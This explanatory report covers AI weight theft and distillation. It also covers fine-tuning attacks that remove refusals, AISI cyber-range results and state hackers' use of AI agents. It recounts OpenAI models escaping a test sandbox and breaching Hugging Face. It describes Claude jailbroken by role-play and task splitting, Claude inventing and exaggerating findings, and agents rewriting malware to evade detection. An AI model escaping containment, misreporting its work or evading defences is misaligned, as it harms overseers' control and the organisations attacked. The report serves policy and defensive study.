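Like Anthropic, OpenAI complained, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, as Just Security reported. On 23 April 2026 the White House made the accusation official in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Asia Times quotes him on "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Kratsios's own words concern accounts that the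 copiers used to question the models, but some coverage made this sound like a break-in. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), for example, described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks.

The fullest official account came on 8 September 2026, when the US signals intelligence agency (NSA), civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) and federal police (FBI) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of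 the campaigns, but did not claim that it ordered them.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek copied "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and query without an account. Anthropic's more specific evidence supports the main accusation despite these slips, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry.

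All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose request data outsiders cannot inspect. The company also has an interest in the result, since it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. Still, it risked its reputation by publishing specific numbers, and it said that other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The campaigns quite likely took place roughly as described.

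### China's reply, and whether distillation is theft

The Chinese government denies the accusations but also defends distillation. A day after the White House memo, a foreign ministry spokesman called its claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Over the summer the dispute turned to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models but argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the translators' summary of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

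After the September advisory, the ministry said that the accusations had no legal basis and that Washington was politicising "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to self-reliance. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the White House memo as part of a new round of technology controls.

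The reply's denial is consistent with its claim that the conduct would be acceptable. But the denial does not address any of Anthropic's specifics, such as the accounts Anthropic traced to staff at named companies. The defence is stronger, because Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

The disagreement over distillation is mostly about permission. A copier who distils a closed model takes only answers, which somebody paid for, and the developer still has everything it had before. But the copiers used false accounts, got around a ban on sales to China and broke terms they had to accept. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic alleged a violation of "corporate law", but in its post Anthropic cited its terms of service and regional restrictions. Breaking a contract is wrong in a different way from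 breaking into a server, and American AI companies are in an awkward position to object to unlicensed learning because they trained their own models on much writing whose authors never agreed to it.

"Theft" is a misleading word for distillation, at least when the subject is weight security, because the copier never has the weights and distillation and weight theft require different defences. Lawmakers may still decide to punish distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill, advanced by a House committee, that would authorise sanctions.

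### How much ability distillation transfers

A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published in November, concludes that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic says the progress depends on them "in significant part". The White House's Kratsios was more cautious about the copies, writing that they cannot replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported his view that the copies only appear to match the originals.

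Measuring how much the American models' answers helped would require training the same model twice, once with those answers and once with an equal amount of other good data. Only the developers accused of copying could make that comparison, and they deny copying, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Copied answers provide too little text to replace the bulk of a model's training, which a company still has to do with its own chips and data. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 1,000 tokens, the copiers collected 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.16% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens originally used to train the small model in Brown and colleagues' compression experiments. With 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would be 1.6%.

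They can matter a great deal late in training, though. A model learns language and facts from trillions of tokens, but developers teach it to reason and use tools with much less material, which is carefully chosen and expensive to produce. Anthropic's table of targets fits this, since the copiers went after reasoning, coding and tool use and ignored general knowledge.

The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, about a month before K3 came out, so the data can have affected only the last stage of K3's training. CBS News reported Moonshot's claim that K3 beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If both claims are true, K3 got some of its skill from Fable 5 but not all of it, since it outperforms Fable 5 on that task. Both claims come from interested parties.

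On this evidence, distillation probably shortens the time a competent developer needs to catch up, perhaps by months, and gives little help to anyone who doesn't already have a strong model.

### Whether distillation makes theft less attractive

Distillation is a cheaper and less risky way for a state to narrow the gap, so it must somewhat reduce the value of stealing weights. Coding and tool use are also the skills needed for hacking, and a distilled model does not automatically inherit the original's refusals. A state that wants a fairly good assistant for its hackers can build on one of these models without accessing an American company's servers.

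Distillation yields little, however, from a model that refuses advanced hacking requests, and nothing from one that the company has not released or offers only to vetted customers. Those are probably the models a military would value most. Distillation also has to start again with each new model, as MiniMax's sudden change of target illustrates, and the developer can interrupt it by closing accounts.

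Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, evidently thinks theft would still add a lot to what distillation provides. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that he warned at the end of September 2026 that stolen weights could wipe out the American lead at a click. He overstates the threat, because a thief would still need the chips to run the model and would have to steal its successor too, but he is right that theft offers more than distillation. Distillation may be nearly good enough for a state that wants a commercial industry, but a state that wants the strongest available model for cyber operations still has a motive to steal.

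### AI agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure in July 2026. The agents gained access to a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models.

Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had breached Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The models had escaped their enclosed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They were looking for the test's solution, not for model weights. Nobody had directed them at Hugging Face, so the breach was an accident rather than misuse.

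The incident still matters for weight security because RAND graded attackers partly by how many people they had. OpenAI's models used a substantial amount of computing, but no team of hackers guided them step by step. If agents can do such work reliably, a small group with enough chips could mount operations that RAND's experts would have expected only from a much larger one. A single case, from a test in which OpenAI had relaxed the usual safeguards, is not enough to show how reliable agents are.

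Developers run their most capable models on their own networks, close to the weights, and the developer in this break-out discovered a route from an enclosed environment to the internet only after its models had used it. A thief inside the network could use the same kind of gap to send the weights out, which strengthens the case for the physical limits on outgoing data that RAND proposed.

CBS News reported that Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyze what the agents had done during its investigation, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. Defenders who rely on closed models need to arrange access for such work before an emergency, or keep a capable open model ready.

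### What a public record leaves out

Companies often learn of breaches late and disclose them even later. The OpenAI intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year. Fireworks first found no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models, then confirmed the access about a month later with help from professional investigators. Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, which suggests that even a well-placed legislator has no complete list. The House report has a classified annex, so some of what the government knows about Chinese AI is secret.

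The known cases also overrepresent public leaks. Anyone can see weights posted on a public forum, but a state that steals a model has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. If it copies the weights without setting off an alarm, the developer may never find out.

How reassuring the lack of recorded thefts is therefore depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If the public would hear of such a theft 90% of the time, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 4%. If the public would hear of it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The second assumption looks closer to the truth for state thefts, because RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret.

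The distillation campaigns provide a little more evidence. The companies behind them probably did not have Claude's weights at the time, because with the weights they would not have needed thousands of false accounts, and MiniMax would not have had to rush to question a new model the day after its release. An intelligence service might have had the weights and kept them to itself.

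## Experiments on fine-tuning models for cyber attack

A state that stole a frontier model would still have to remove its refusals and perhaps train it to hack. Researchers can try both steps on open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights as a thief would. Their experiments suggest that refusals are easy to remove and that extra training in hacking adds little. The thief's gain therefore depends mostly on how capable the stolen model already was.

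### Removing refusals

Refusal training does not erase what a model has already learned. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models with and without safety training and found that the training mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts by agreeing instead of apologizing tends to go on to help. Further training therefore only has to reverse this small change to remove the refusals.

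Experiments in 2023 showed that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Even harmless training data weakened the refusals somewhat, so customers could weaken them by accident. Gade, Lermen and colleagues, in *BadLlama*, worked from downloaded weights, as a thief would. They removed the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, did the same to a 70-billion-parameter model in half an hour on a single chip.

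Those models are weak by today's standards, but safety training has not become much harder to undo since. OpenAI tried undoing the safety training of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and after mild adjustments the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

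Some newer models have hardly any safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined two leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeat attempts. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped write attack code and carry out offensive operations without refusing.

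There is less evidence about the models that a thief would most want, because outsiders don't have the weights of closed frontier models and so cannot publish attempts to remove their refusals. However, the published attempts cover models from 13 billion to about 120 billion parameters, and none suggests that refusals become harder to remove as models grow, although larger models mainly require more hardware.

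### Training gpt-oss to hack

Wallace and colleagues also wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods to try to maximise the model's skill in biology and hacking.

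To train the model in hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The training set contained 264 challenges from high-school and university competitions, together with some of no stated level. The model worked in a terminal with standard security-testing software and could browse the web, except for pages with solutions to the challenges. The researchers used Cybench, a separate public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training.

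They then tested the model on professional-level challenges it had not seen and on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. They compared it with o3, at the time one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

Training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. All the models, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges unless the researchers gave them hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions by a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next moves. Neither added more than four percentage points.

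In biology the same approach worked much better, and the difference between the two fields explains a good deal about what theft is worth.

| Possible source of improvement | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Large gain on some tests. The released model scored 0 on one because it refused to answer | None, because the released model never refused on these tests |
| Web browsing | Helped, because many questions turn on facts that the model can look up | The trained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress 4% of the time |
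| Practice in the field | Some gain, though the model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No clear gain |

Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. It misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, gave up on promising approaches and guessed. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, so fine-tuning it on a few hundred hacking puzzles could not add much.

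OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI uses that level for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The company had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it used better training methods than most attackers have. The paper also warns that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues.

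The study still falls short of testing a true "worst case". Its training data covered cryptography puzzles well but included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A state intelligence service could train on records of its own operations, which would be far better material. The cyber ranges were also too hard to detect progress, since a very weak model could improve and still score zero. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the study cannot show whether some of them would have benefited more from the training.

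Even so, the study supports a guess about stolen models. If a model's hacking skill is limited mostly by its general ability to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, then someone who steals a model that is better at these things also gets most of the hacking skill. Tests of frontier models in 2026 fit this guess well.

### Weights that resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. They usually measure resistance in steps, where each step updates the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. An attacker needs more computing power and data to remove a safeguard that withstands more steps.

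*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The paper reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, although the method reduced the model's ordinary ability somewhat.

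Later in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In some cases, small changes in how they ran the fine-tuning defeated the safeguards. The designers had tested against the attacks they expected, but an attacker can try others. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. They could undo the best available unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

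Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better than adding safeguards afterward. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found through search, so the protection covers only information that an attacker cannot find elsewhere.

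Removing only part of the biology text from a model's training data probably doesn't do much to limit its biology ability. OpenAI had cut several sources of biology text in gpt-oss's training data by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

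None of this offers much hope of stopping a stolen model from being used for hacking. The *Deep Ignorance* tests used 300 million tokens, less than a third of the billion that Brown and colleagues used just to repair a compressed model, so a state would not find the effort unusual. More importantly, a developer can remove knowledge about biological weapons without spoiling the product because the subject is narrow, whereas hacking relies on the knowledge of programming, networks and operating systems that customers pay for. A developer could leave out specialised attack techniques, but the gpt-oss results suggest that specialised material matters less than general competence.

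### Frontier models on simulated networks

AISI has built several cyber ranges to find out how far models get on their own. Its best-known one, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, that ends with taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

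In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of The Last Ones, a cyber range. A month later, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave AISI's results for a newer version of the same Anthropic model. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest range, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

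| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
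| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

The Zero Energy tests most closely match a thief's situation, because AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models had to gain control of the research domain's main administrator account. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they did this by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

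GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are general language models, and their skill at cyber attacks came from general-purpose training. This fits the guess that someone who stole a model's weights would not need to do much fine-tuning.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimate becomes unreliable for the longest tasks because only six take eight hours or more, few of those have timings from human experts, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

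### What the ranges leave out

In The Last Ones, nobody defends or monitors the network, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automated protection, but it has no security team or AI system to respond to intrusions. AISI also had to switch off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026, and the network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. Old machines would make a real network easier to attack, and cloud services would at least make it different.

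A mistake in the setup also helped the models. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that the models began with more access to internal systems than it had intended, though without login credentials. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after gaining initial access than of its ability to gain that access.

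The models may be weaker at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, found a sharp rise in the model's ability to find and exploit serious flaws, but the model scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluators saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because AISI left some protections out of Zero Energy.

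Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of professional-level challenges. An attacker can make that many attempts while searching a copy of public software for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failures on a live network would give the attacker away. A success rate of 3 in 10 on an unguarded cyber range could similarly be much lower against a company whose staff notice the first failure.

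The tests may also understate the danger. AISI says that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve the models' results, and it did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. State hackers would almost certainly work alongside the models, at least at first, and handle the parts the models do badly.

According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concluded that the Zero Energy test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

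### The hardware a thief needs

To run a model at a useful speed, the thief has to fit its weights into the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, a widely used chip for this purpose, has 141 GB. Manufacturers sell servers with eight of these chips, enough to hold a 1 TB model. The 3.6 TB model in Brown and colleagues' estimate would need at least 26 chips, or four such servers, each costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some current models may be several times larger, but even those would need a few racks of equipment, not a vast data centre.

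That is enough to run the model for a small team. Attacking many targets at once takes more, and AISI's figures give an idea of how much. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra processed about 1,300 tokens a second, but most of them were probably text it was rereading, which takes less computing than writing new text.

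At $168 a run, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, and RAND's $1 million ceiling for an OC3 operation would pay for almost 6,000. But $168 is the price AISI paid, and a developer spreads the cost of its chips over millions of customers. A thief with only a few users would leave expensive servers idle much of the time and pay more per run.

Fine-tuning takes more memory than running the model, because the training software has to track how to change each weight. Removing refusals is quick, but trying to add skill on the scale of the gpt-oss study could cost millions of dollars, and more for a larger model. That study gained so little that a thief with a strong stolen model might sensibly skip trying to add skill. Criminals who rented machines for either kind of fine-tuning would also take the risk of putting a famous company's stolen weights on someone else's hardware.

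### How long the advantage lasts

A thief gains nothing from a stolen model if an equally good one is free to download. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI made this estimate by matching each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even then. So the estimate describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.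 AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, used an index of cyber benchmarks to place the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Haigh cited a lag of four to six months and expected open models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. OpenAI began releasing that model in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put its open equivalent between January and April 2027.

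The advantage lasts for the lag minus the time the theft takes after the model's release. Brown and colleagues estimate that this time ranges from minutes to years, depending mainly on how much data leaves the company's servers.

| Time from release to a complete copy | Advantage left with a lag of 4 months | Advantage left with a lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | About 4 months | About 7 months |
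| 100 days | About 3 weeks | Between 3 and 4 months |
| 188 days | None | Between 3 and 4 weeks |

An egress limit that holds a thief to the slower speeds therefore removes most of a stolen model's value. This calculation assumes that the thief starts copying on the day of release, which not every thief could manage. A thief who takes the model before release gains more, because the months the developer spends on testing add to the thief's advantage.

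It is harder to say how much stronger the stolen model would be. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. But success in attacks does not rise as smoothly as ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older than GPT-6 Astra, failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. A few months' lead would matter greatly to a thief whose target is about that difficult, but it might not help one who wants to break into a poorly defended company, because an open model can already do that. By AISI's figures, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with easy targets would do better with an open model.

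The lag could also widen. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on flaws in the Chrome browser but stayed far behind the leading American models.

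AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the best closed models before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. If a state stole the weights, defenders would lose that time only against that state, since it has no reason to share them.

The gains from stealing a model can also outlast its lead over freely available models. In four months, a single copy of the model could complete about 190 consecutive runs of 15.4 hours, and a state could run many copies at once. The state would keep any documents it stole in that time. Hackers also often leave themselves a hidden way back into networks they have broken into, so the state could keep its access long after an equally good model became free to download.

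## Reports of state-linked hackers using AI

Most of what the public knows about state hackers' use of AI comes from the companies that run the models and from security firms that investigate break-ins. Until late 2025, these companies mostly described hackers using AI to do routine work somewhat faster. In 2026 they began to describe small groups that leave most of an attack to AI agents, though the attacks still use methods that defenders have known for years.

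### Early reports

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used the models to look up companies and security tools, translate technical papers, fix scripts and draft phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI judged that its models gave them only limited help beyond what tools without AI already offered.

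Later reports were similar for more than a year. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in November 2025 that hackers had used Google's Gemini mostly to save time up to January 2025, but that some had since started to experiment with malware that itself uses a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts whose users asked for help with phishing and malware. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and OpenAI thought the activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence. But IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI still saw no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities.

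### GTG-1002

A month later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a more ambitious operation. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got into a small number of them.

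Claude would normally refuse such work, so the hackers pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then scouted the networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data it found, mostly with publicly available security tools. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in.

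According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That figure describes the share of the hands-on work, so it may understate the human role. An agent can run a thousand scans while a person makes a single, possibly more important, decision about whom to attack.

Claude also made mistakes that a human hacker probably would not. Anthropic reported that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

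Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing they could check. Reports on hacking campaigns normally list technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses or file fingerprints, so that other defenders can search their own systems for them, but Anthropic's report had none. Critics also pointed out that the hackers had used ordinary tools, and that AI companies benefit from stories about how powerful their AI is. The website AI CERTs also mentions researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

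The criticism of the evidence is fair, because nobody outside Anthropic and the authorities it informed could confirm that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, or how much of it Claude had done. But a company that only wanted to advertise its model had little reason to mention Claude's invented findings. Attacks that other firms investigated in 2026 have made the general account more believable, though they do not confirm the details.

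### Agents in state operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the report includes technical traces for several cases. Two of the groups it describes appear to have links to states, though the link is much weaker for one.

GTG-20006 spied on government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 used Claude to build its tools, run its phishing campaigns and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and rewrote it until it evaded them.

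Once a security company recognises a piece of malware, the attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing it, and defenders rely on that setback. If AI agents can write the replacement overnight, detection still protects current victims but sets the attackers back much less. Anthropic said that attackers could outrun defenders in this way "at least in theory".

The evidence is better for this case than for GTG-1002. In July 2026, Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, which used hotel guest WiFi. Anthropic also described the results in some detail, including the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A human still chose the targets.

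GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two members were undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security products around the clock for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies of the products in its laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month.

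Anthropic called this espionage, and part of the operation collected material that matched Chinese intelligence interests, but Anthropic did not show that a government had ordered the work. One of the students was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a state espionage team. Much of the activity would also fit students building their skills and a private collection of exploits.

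Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that the North Korean group APT45 had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test the code that exploits them. Google thought work on this scale would be impractical without AI. By September, Google had also seen a China-linked group try to design an automated attack framework with Gemini. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the framework.

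The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, concern scams and influence operations, and none is a network intrusion. This may reflect what OpenAI chose to publish as much as what its users did.

### The ConnectWise attack

In the best-documented case, reported from the victims' side, Microsoft in October 2026 blamed a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, for breaking into ConnectWise, an American company that makes software for firms that manage other companies' computers. The group used ARTEX, a free program meant for penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a client's weaknesses. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. It connects to whatever model the user chooses and uses several agents to scout the target, break in and steal data.

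Microsoft said the group had targeted hundreds of organisations and had gained high-level access within three hours several times. It also said that most of the targeting failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). ConnectWise agreed that a China-aligned group was probably responsible. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise* reported the Chinese embassy's protest against "smears".

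The agents' speed did not always help. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts in eight organisations, at up to 2,900 a minute, and all of them failed. The group got into customers' systems with stolen credentials that ConnectWise's own applications used to sign in. It is unclear how the group stole them or what part AI played in the theft.

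Accounts of the damage differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Number of customer systems | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Systems the group tried to sign in to, according to Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Systems where the security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address |
| More than 300 | Those where Huntress saw the sign-in succeed |
| 162 | Unauthorised sign-ins that Huntress had confirmed a day earlier |

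The FBI used the largest number and wrote that the attack "enabled access" to that many systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Huntress also noticed that the attackers had gone through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, as a script would. A hacker could have written such a script twenty years ago, so signing in to hundreds of systems with a working key did not require AI. AI probably did help the attackers prepare and decide what to do inside each system.

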